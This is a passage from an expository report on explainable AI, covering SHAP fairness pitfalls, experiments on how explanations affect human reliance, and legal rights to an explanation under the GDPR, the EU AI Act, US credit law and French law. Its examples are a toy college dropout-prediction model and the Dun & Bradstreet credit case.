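In the Shapley calculation, part-time enrolment adds 10 points to the example student's score. This doesn't prove unfair treatment, because part-time students may leave more often, in which case the extra points could make the score more accurate. The points also never change a decision in this model.

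But an attribution of zero wouldn't prove that the model was fair. Part-time students with jobs may log in only every other weekend, so the login feature could work against them even if the formula left out part-time enrolment. The Dutch grant rule produced unequal treatment in a similar way. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls it "correlation laundering" when stand-in features absorb the attribution that would otherwise go to a protected trait. *FairLint-DL* (2026) analysed a network trained on the Adult dataset and found that race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, even though one racial group received the favourable prediction only 56% as often as another.

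*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proposes a method for identifying proxies in a single decision. The method requires matching people of equal aptitude across groups, and people may well disagree about how to do that.

People can also miss blatant discrimination. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Participants saw its predictions for eight candidates. Of the 28 who got only basic information, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the groups that also saw accuracy figures or details of similar candidates, and none of the 83 participants fully worked out the rule. Correll and colleagues deliberately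 left out feature importance, so they didn't test SHAP, which would probably have revealed such a simple rule.

To find out whether the toy model is unfair, the college needs to compare the model's predictions with what happened to each group. The table shows two imaginary colleges that use the same formula, so the example student would get the same attributions at both.

| | Full-time, both colleges | Part-time, college A | Part-time, college B |
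|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged | 46 | 36 | 36 |
| Left | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Left without a flag | 10 (25% of leavers) | 10 (25%) | 20 (50%) |
| Stayed despite a flag | 16 (10% of stayers) | 6 (10%) | 16 (27%) |

At college A, each kind of error is as common for part-time students as for full-time students. At college B, the model misses half of the part-time students who leave and wrongly flags more than a quarter of those who stay. The college should also check whether students with the same score leave equally often in both groups, a test that Wisconsin's system failed.

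These measures can conflict. Even at college A, 83% of flagged part-time students go on to leave, compared with 65% of flagged full-time students, because part-time students leave more often overall. The college has to decide which errors matter most. If a flag brings tutoring, the main harm is to students who leave without having been flagged, but if it counts against a student, wrong flags are worse.

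*Using Explainable AI to Diagnose Institutional Inequality in Student Dropout* examines students the model missed at a university in northern Vietnam. It reports that rural and ethnic minority students had higher predicted risks but were less likely to be flagged. Its counterfactuals also showed that these students would have needed larger changes than other groups to bring their predicted risk below the threshold. The study interprets the size of these changes as a measure of the burden the institution places on the students, not of their effort.

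Error rates for small groups are uncertain. With only 40 part-time leavers, the 50% figure for college B has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Tutoring can also distort the rates, much as intensive care distorted the asthma data, because flagged students who stay thanks to the help will look wrongly flagged. The college could avoid this by calculating the rates for a year in which it produced scores but did not yet act on them.

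## Showing explanations to teachers, doctors and other decision-makers

An explanation can pass every technical test and still not help the teacher who reads it. The teacher may ignore it, or may find it so convincing that they stop checking the prediction. The only way to find out whether an explanation helps is to watch people make decisions with it.

### Trust, reliance and better decisions

Experiments on explanations measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse.

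| Outcome | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Feeling trust | Participants rate how competent or understandable the model seems |
| Relying on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong | Participants answer, see the prediction and answer again, and researchers count the changes for better and for worse |
| Deciding better | Researchers compare final decisions with the correct answers, or follow what happens to the people concerned |

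Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argued that explanations should produce the right amount of trust. People who trust a model too little ignore its correct advice, and people who trust it too much tend to follow it when it is wrong, which is called overreliance. Ratings of explanations don't measure whether people trust the model too little or too much. *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025), for example, had 12 participants rate a dashboard without explanations, with teachers' explanations and with a language model's. The ratings may show which version people like, but not whether it would help them judge a student more accurately.

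People can also make better decisions without getting better at spotting a model's bad advice. Suppose a teacher and a model each predict whether 100 students will drop out. Both are right about 60 students and both are wrong about 10. Only the model is right about 20, and only the teacher is right about the other 10. If the teacher follows the model in a random half of their disagreements, the teacher gets 75 students right on average. If explanations lead the teacher to follow the model every time, the figure rises to 80. But if the model later gets worse, so that only the model is right about 10 students and only the teacher is right about 20, always following it gets 70 right, while following it half the time would still get 75 right on average.

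*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, measured trust and reliance separately. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from a model. About half also saw SHAP attributions. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it err. The attributions made the model seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent were less likely to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, other things being equal. But these people also thought the model more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more switches from correct answers to wrong ones. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, so the links between attitudes and mistakes are correlations.

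A trial of explanations needs a group that sees predictions without them, so that researchers can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Testing the conditions in a fixed order can also obscure the effect of explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes data from a skin-cancer study in which clinicians diagnosed the same images three times, first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and then with explanations as well. Any gain in the last round could have come from the explanations or from a third look at the images.

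### Which explanations educators trusted

Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting the Explainers*, interviewed 26 university educators, five of them as a pilot. The other 21 each considered two courses for which a neural network had predicted who would pass. For each course they saw three unlabelled charts of feature importance. One came from LIME and one from SHAP. The researchers made the third deliberately inaccurate by presenting signs of passing in CEM's output as signs of failing. The table shows which chart the educators trusted most.

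| Course | SHAP | LIME | Inaccurate chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, partly in class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The inaccurate chart got 12 of the 42 choices, close to the 14 expected if everyone had picked at random. Only three of the 21 educators chose the same method for both courses, partly because the group's preference changed so much between courses. Nobody chose LIME for numerical analysis, but nine of the same 11 people chose it for geomatics. The educators seem to have judged each chart by what it showed about the course.

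Swamy and colleagues suspect that educators chose whichever chart fitted their existing beliefs, but the evidence for this is weak. Before seeing the charts, the educators picked the features they expected to matter most, and these agreed with the chart they later trusted in only about 26% of cases.

Even so, 18 of the 21 (86%) suggested at least one improvement to a course, such as spreading problems more evenly over the weeks or making videos shorter. Experienced teachers might have suggested these things anyway, and the study had no group that worked without explanations. Nobody tested the ideas on students. The charts also averaged feature importance over many students, so a teacher might react differently to an explanation about one student.

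In *Beyond Scores*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used explanations to train teachers. Their platform estimates which concepts a pupil has mastered, then explains why it reached one diagnosis instead of another and what would have changed the diagnosis. In a controlled study with 21 trainee teachers, they found preliminary evidence that the platform reduced errors in assessing pupils. In interviews, the trainees moved from relying on scores to citing evidence. The study took a single session, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts.

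Before designing the platform, Wei and colleagues interviewed seven working teachers. All of them wanted to know the reasons for an AI's assessment, and six said they would challenge a result that conflicted with their own judgement. Teachers who say this in an interview may still not read explanations carefully when they have many students to get through.

### Predicting dropout with an AI's help

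Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, used a task similar to the college's. They showed 283 online participants real student records from a Portuguese university, including grades, credits, family background and debts. Participants predicted whether each of 15 students would drop out, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. Some also saw which features had influenced the AI's prediction, shown through highlighting, a bar chart or text. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

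Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's advice to 72.3% after it. But a participant who copied the AI every time would have scored 73%, so people and AI together did no better than the AI alone. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, the participant switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Participants could therefore tell good advice from bad, but not very well.

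Text explanations were the most persuasive. People with no experience of AI who read text switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and in 73% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. These comparisons are rough because the text and bar-chart groups took part in a later round, with a different AI from the one used for the highlighting and no-explanation groups. Some of the difference may therefore come from the AI.

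Many participants barely read the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one of them as an attention test, and 87% of those who took the test missed it. Those who missed it weren't necessarily careless, because everyone had already given the correct answer for that student and the AI agreed. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means a teacher who shares the model's mistake is less likely to study the explanation that could reveal it.

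The participants were not teachers, and their answers couldn't affect the students. The field experiment at the University of Bamberg involved students taking a real course, but the advice went to the students themselves, so a college can't use it to judge whether explanations help staff to decide.

### The average effect of explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines 33 studies in which people chose between two or more answers. It shows how much the measured effects depend on the comparison group. Effects are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

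| Comparison | Participants | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explained predictions against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explained predictions against predictions alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the predictions. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, adding explanations would raise their average accuracy by about one point.

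Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as poorly documented randomisation or selective reporting. Compared with predictions alone, explanations had an effect of 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the true effect could be zero.

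The type of explanation made no clear difference. The estimates were 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the gaps between them could easily be due to chance. These studies tested only whether people chose the right answer, so counterfactuals may still be useful for advising a student on what to change.

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) used a harder test, asking whether people working with an AI did better than whichever of the two was more accurate alone. Explanations can pass Haag's test but fail this one. Suppose teachers get 70% of cases right alone, 78% with a model's predictions and 79% with explanations too, while the model alone gets 85%. The explanations add one percentage point, but the college would get more cases right by using the model's predictions unchanged.

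Berger and colleagues reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and recorded whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. Only 10 studies gave this feedback. When participants had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

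Feedback may help by letting people learn when the reasons in an explanation accompany a correct prediction. But none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. The positive estimate is also based on only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. The finding justifies a randomised trial, but is not yet a reliable estimate of the effect of feedback in a college.

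### Skin diseases, doctors and the public

An average can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI that was right about 10 of them. The table shows how many percentage points the AI's advice added to accuracy.

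| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written explanations did better overall because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. Written explanations would do worse than bare predictions if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time and people reacted the same way.

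A model can be accurate overall while most of its flags are wrong, as in the hypothetical physics exam from Kieser and colleagues. If a college explains only the flags from such a model, a persuasive paragraph attached to each one could easily mislead teachers more often than it helps them.

Doctors reacted differently. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the disease in each photograph. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The researchers describe the doctors as resilient to the AI's errors. Their medical knowledge probably helped, but they had so few correct answers to begin with that wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much.

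*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. That result could be due to chance. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), average accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with written explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The written explanations did make doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

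In another medical study, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several formats for a language model's explanations on physicians, including general and specialised radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning gave results 7.2% better than the model's output without an explanation and 9.7% better than a list of possible diagnoses. A specialist can check each step against the case, which most members of the public can't do with a paragraph about moles. However, the doctors were working on written test cases, and the advantage over unexplained output was only modestly significant (P = 0.040).

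### Written rationales in a screening competition

Checking is harder when a decision has no agreed right answer, as in admissions or grant funding. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested written rationales on such a decision in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Their 228 screeners, 72 of them experts according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, decided which of 48 entries to a global health competition should go forward. One group worked alone, another saw recommendations from GPT-4, and a third saw the same recommendations with rationales.

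The rationales made screeners more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions compared with recommendations alone. In an earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), screeners given rationales followed the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, with no significant difference on objective ones. Experts and non-experts reacted similarly, unlike the doctors and the public in the skin study.

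Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version of the paper, in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. In the 2025 version, both had beaten screening without AI, so the later analysis strengthens the case against rationales. The harm came mostly from rejections, as screeners who read the AI's reasons for rejecting an entry were more likely to turn down entries that an independent expert panel would have kept.

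The study judged quality by the panel's opinion, not by how the projects later turned out. The explanations it tested were also a language model's prose, which may not describe how the model reached its recommendation, and a SHAP chart may be less persuasive. But a college that turned its SHAP values into fluent paragraphs could run into the same problem even if every number was correct.

People may also prefer not to see an explanation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers. They often chose not to find out why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, even though the explanation could have shown whether race or gender played a part. They skipped explanations most often when their bonuses depended on repayment. A lender that provides explanations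 therefore can't assume that its staff will use them to look for bias.

### Choosing how to present a prediction

The best-supported change is to have people judge the case before they see the prediction. In the skin study, both doctors and the public did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its advice first. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment that tested this and other measures that made people think for themselves. These measures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, though participants liked them less. At the college, a teacher could write down whether they think the example student is at risk before seeing the score of 80.

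A drawback is that people may become attached to their first answer. Spillner's participants were less likely to switch when they had spent longer on theirs, and when they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer about half the time. The college could avoid some of this by combining the two judgements with a fixed rule, such as offering help if either the teacher or the model flags a student. Berger and colleagues note that statistical combinations of independent judgements often outperform both people and AI, and *Beyond AI advice* also reports that combining judgements this way improves accuracy. The college would need to test this rule, since it would also lead to offering help to more students who don't need it.

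A college could also explain the model in general before anyone uses it. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments, one with 149 German estate agents who predicted apartment prices and one with 200 finance and insurance professionals who predicted loan repayments. For each case, they could make the prediction themselves or leave it to an AI. At the start, some participants saw charts of how each feature generally affected the AI's predictions, along with three examples. Those who did became better at judging their own ability, left more cases to the AI, and chose those cases better.

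The charts helped mainly when they showed that the AI's reasoning differed from the participants' own, which made participants less overconfident. Teachers might benefit from a short session, before the term's first flags arrive, on how much weight the model gives to missing assignments. However, the experiments tested whether people knew when to hand over a decision, not whether they could spot a particular wrong prediction.

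Feedback looks promising, but it is hard to provide for dropout predictions. A teacher may wait months to learn whether a student left, and a student may stay because the teacher helped. The college could instead let teachers practise on past students whose outcomes it already knows, ideally from a year before it began acting on the scores. The practice cases should include predictions that were confident but wrong, so that teachers see convincing explanations of wrong predictions. Berger and colleagues did not test this approach directly, but their results make it worth trying.

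Berger and colleagues report that, in the original meta-analysis of the 74 studies, displaying an AI's confidence did not help people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. There is still a good case for telling teachers how often flags are wrong, because teachers can't work this out from the score. In the physics-exam example, "30 of the 80 students we flagged went on to fail" is probably more useful than a confidence percentage for each student, though these studies did not compare them.

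Showing fewer features is common advice, but it has had little direct testing. Matschak and colleagues limited the number of features in their explanations because earlier work had found that this helps people decide, and Berger and colleagues cite similar findings about human judgement in general. Neither study compared short explanations with long ones. Which features can safely be left out depends on the reader's task. A teacher who wants to know why the college flagged the example student needs to see only the missing login and assignments, since part-time enrolment doesn't change the flag. An administrator checking how the model treats part-time students needs the full list, so the college could show two features by default and let staff open the rest.

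## What the law requires a person to be told

So far the college has chosen which explanations to give, but in some places a person can demand one. The most detailed rules are European. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes a significant, purely automated decision about them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of the argument in February 2025.

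### The refusal of a €10 phone contract

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told her little more than that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to say more, and lost in 2019.

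The agency still gave her no more information, and the Vienna city authorities, who were supposed to enforce the judgment, decided that it had already done enough. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert listed what the agency would have to disclose: CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check all this.

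There was good reason to want a check, because the information the agency had sent CK showed that she had very good credit, while the actual assessment had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand how the organisation used that data. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, and the organisation cannot withhold it because the calculation is complicated.

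The Court derived this standard from the purpose of the right. Someone subject to a purely automated decision can give their point of view and contest the decision, but they need to understand the reasons to do either properly. The Court therefore rejected both a complex formula by itself, such as an algorithm, and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's list would have let a statistician check CK's score, but it would not have adequately explained the score to CK.

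The Court did suggest that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017 partly with the GDPR in mind. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, also argues that counterfactuals might suit the ruling. But the Court said only that a national court could find this sufficient, and it kept the requirement to show which data the organisation used.

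The example student could be told, "If you had logged in, we would not have flagged you." That is true and easy to understand, but it covers only one of the three features. Part-time enrolment also raises the score, but it would be missing from any list of single changes that remove the flag. A better answer would name all three features and give the score, the threshold, and how far changing each feature would have moved the score.

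*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that, before the 2025 ruling, an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the weights they used across all cases. That position is now hard to defend, since those weights may not explain why the person who asked got their result.

The Court also distinguished the right to an explanation from the general right of access, which CK could use to check that her data were correct and to see the credit profile itself. If the profile contradicted what the agency had told her, the agency had to explain the difference. A student at the college who suspects a mistake in the assignment record can therefore ask for the record without showing that anyone made an automated decision.

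### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet relied on an Austrian law that generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

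Under this compromise, CK might never see the formula, but the agency can't decide by itself that the formula is secret. Somebody independent can also compare the formula with the explanation, which would have been useful in a case where the two seemed to conflict. A college that buys its scores may not have the disputed information to hand over, so it would need a contract that obliges the vendor to supply it.

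### When a score is already a decision

The right to an explanation of the logic applies only to automated decisions, and Dun & Bradstreet did not itself refuse the phone contract. The CJEU had already dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, keep or end a contract. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties then fall on the agency as well as the lender. Otherwise, a refused borrower could face a lender that doesn't know how the agency calculated the score and an agency that says it made no decision.

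A company that sells dropout scores could be in the same position as SCHUFA, but only if the decision based on the score has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a student a place or a grant would probably qualify, but offering tutoring to a flagged student probably would not.

How much the staff rely on the score also matters. The Court gave no percentage, so a college's claim that its teachers make the decisions would be more convincing if its records showed that teachers sometimes depart from the score. If a teacher really weighs the whole file, the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic may not apply, but the student could still ask for the data and the score.

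### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly fills this gap. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person is involved in the decision. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

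Annex III of the Act lists four educational uses as high-risk:

- deciding on admission, or assigning people to institutions
- assessing learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- judging what level of education a person should receive or can have access to
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

The list clearly covers an essay grader used for final marks and a program that scans exam recordings. It doesn't name dropout prediction. The toy model might fall under the third use if the college moved flagged students to a lower-level course, but probably not if it only phoned them.

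The starting date of Article 86 is hard to establish. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems and the main duties of those who build and use them. For education and the other uses in Annex III, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the provisions on dates do not mention it, so it should follow the Act's general starting date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives that date as 2 August 2026.

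That is the most natural reading, but it may be of little help to a student in December 2026. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not apply yet. The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was in service before the postponed date in December 2027, the Act binds the organisations that use it only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. This covers every high-risk system that a college uses today. Read literally, the right exists but hardly anyone has to honour it yet. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include those in state schools and universities, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

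A court might read these provisions more favorably to students. Either way, the delay doesn't affect the GDPR, so a college that makes purely automated admissions decisions already has to explain them.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Credit scoring is also on the AI Act's high-risk list, but Górski argues that Article 86 doesn't apply to it because the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive already provides a right to an explanation. The directive applies from 20 November 2026 and covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. Borrowers therefore keep the right even if a loan officer is involved, whereas under the GDPR they might lose it. They can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their view and ask for a review.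 Because this is a directive, borrowers have to rely on the national laws that implement it.

Górski complains that "logic" remains vague. It could mean anything from a bare statement that the lender used an AI system to a full set of formulas. The directive is clearer about what data lenders may use, limiting them to relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. If an explanation showed that the system gave weight to someone's social network, it could be evidence that the lender had broken the rules.

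Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, they must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or say how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be the actual ones, even if their connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is sufficient.

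In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a circular that lenders who use complex algorithms are not exempt from the duty to give applicants specific reasons for adverse credit decisions. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it would still apply in 2026 without the circular. The bureau's November 2025 proposal to narrow Regulation B concerned other matters, mainly unintentional discrimination.

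The commentary allows more than one way of choosing the reasons, and the method can change which reasons the applicant is given. A lender may compare the applicant with people who only just qualified, or with all applicants. Suppose the flag were a refusal of credit, and the 100 students from the TreeSHAP example all studied part-time. Five of them have missing assignments but have logged in, and they score 45, so they only just qualify.

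| Example student compared with | Points for missing login | Points for missing assignments |
|---|---|---|
| The five students who only just escape a flag | 35 | 0 |
| All 100 students | 14.1 | 34.4 |

These SHAP values are computed as if the features were uncorrelated. One letter would list the missing login as the main reason for the refusal, and the other would list the missing assignments. Both letters would describe the model accurately, but the applicant would see only one.

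### Houston's teachers and a secret formula

Public bodies in the United States also have to respect the constitutional right to due process. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court considered a school district's use of statistical estimates of how much teachers had improved their pupils' test results. The district rated teachers partly on these estimates and used them in decisions about whom to dismiss. A private company, SAS, calculated the estimates and kept its equations and code secret.

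The court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to make sure that their scores were correct. The district did not check the scores either. If it found an error in one teacher's data, it would not simply correct that teacher's score, because the company would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score.

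The ruling did not finally decide whether the district had violated the teachers' rights, and the court rejected their separate claim that the formula was too irrational to use. The court also saw no need to make SAS disclose its secrets, reasoning that if a secret formula is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop using it for such decisions. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

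A chart of SHAP values would not have helped these teachers much. It would have shown how much each input contributed to the score, but a teacher whose score was based on the wrong pupils' results needed to check the inputs and repeat the calculation.

A year earlier, Wisconsin's highest court had been more tolerant of secrecy in *State v. Loomis*, a case about a COMPAS score used in sentencing. Górski notes that, because the sentence had a separate rationale, the court accepted that nobody could explain the score. An institution can therefore better defend using a secret score if it can justify the decision without the score.

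### French administrative decisions and Parcoursup

French law has a broad duty to explain algorithms in government. When a public authority bases a decision about an individual on an algorithm, it generally has to say so. On request, the Code of Relations between the Public and the Administration requires it to provide, in intelligible form:

- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision
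- the data it used and where they came from
- the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, applied to the person's own case
- the operations it carried out.

For the example student, a French public college could write out the sum 10 + 10 + 20 + 5 + 25 + 10 = 80 and say what each number stands for. This would be difficult with a black box such as a forest of 500 trees, which has no short list of weights. SHAP values are not a real substitute because the model never uses them. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council went further, ruling that an authority can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The authority must be able to explain in detail how the algorithm reached its result.

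University admissions are an exception. Applicants use a national platform, Parcoursup, and some universities use their own algorithms to help sort applications before a committee ranks them. To keep the committees' discussions private, a 2018 law treats the ordinary duty as met if applicants know they can ask for the criteria and methods used to assess them, and for the educational reasons for the decision. In 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, held that only applicants could request this information, which ruled out a students' union that had asked a university for its algorithm. In 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld the exception, but required each institution to publish its criteria after the admissions round and say how far it used an algorithm.

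In principle, then, a French citizen can learn more about the algorithm behind a tax bill than about the one behind a university rejection. The exception isn't entirely bad for applicants, though, because an explanation such as "Your marks in mathematics were too low for this engineering course" may be more useful than a set of weights, provided it is the real reason.

### How well SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals fit these duties

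None of these laws requires a particular explanation method.

| Rule | What the person should learn | Tool that comes closest | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after Dun & Bradstreet | Which data the organisation used, how, and with what result | Counterfactuals, with a list of all the features | Whether the data were correct |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Counterfactuals or SHAP | What the staff did with the score |
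| Consumer Credit Directive | The logic, risks and effects of the processing | Counterfactuals, with a global summary | Risks, such as how often the model is wrong |
| US credit rules | The principal reasons for refusal | SHAP, with a suitable reference | Little that the rules demand |
| French administrative code | Parameters and weights applied to the case | A readable formula | Little, if the formula is short |

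Counterfactuals are usually the safest explanation to give the person affected, because they are easy to check against the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise assigns counterfactuals to the affected person, and SHAP and LIME mainly to developers, auditors and people who review decisions. It warns that counterfactuals can reveal how to game a model.

The CJEU suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. SHAP doesn't show this, because a Shapley value isn't the change that would follow from altering one feature. LIME can come closer with a narrow neighbourhood, but its estimates can vary between runs. An organisation that has to describe the procedure "actually applied" would be taking a risk if it relied on a LIME fit it hadn't tested.

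Legal researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) found that data protection law, product safety and liability rules, and the duties of company managers each require different properties of an explanation, and that existing methods don't fully provide them. The methods fell short mainly on correctness, which this field also calls faithfulness, and on estimates of how confident a reader can be in the explanation. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts about explanations from XAI methods and could not conclude that any one method complies with the GDPR.

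One response is to attach more information to each explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes cards backed by mathematical guarantees and gives two examples, one for counterfactuals about loans and one for SHAP in medical diagnosis. Such cards could help with correctness and confidence, but they can't supply a reason missing from the explanation.

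Górski thinks technical explanations have a more basic problem. They describe how a system arrived at a result, but a person who wants to challenge a decision needs to know what justifies it. Nobody expects a judge to describe the nerve signals behind a verdict. Just as a court cannot justify a judgment merely by saying that an expert recommended it, a bank should not be able to justify a lending decision merely by citing a credit score. Górski wants lenders to set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them to the decision.

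This is persuasive as a complaint about charts of feature weights. A student who is told that missing assignments contributed 37.5 points still doesn't know why the college thinks missing assignments matter, or why it flags people at 50. But a bank could write a sensible justification for refusing almost any borrower, whatever had really affected the score. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules because the models can make things up. The danger is that they would give fluent reasons that don't match the calculation, which is what CK needed protection from.

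The two kinds of account are therefore most useful together. The technical one shows which facts affected the score, and the justification gives the institution's reasons for letting those facts count. If the institution can't find an acceptable reason for using a feature that affected the score, it has found a possible problem with its model before the person replies.

*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic, calling rights to explanation reassuring but misleading because legal and machine reasoning are so different. This is a fair warning about complex models, but it applies less to a short, readable formula, which is another reason to choose one.

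### A checklist for answering a request

An institution that receives a request could work through these steps:

1. Find out which law applies and when the answer is due. Under the GDPR the limit is normally one month.
2. Ask what the person wants: their data, the score, the reasons or a new decision.
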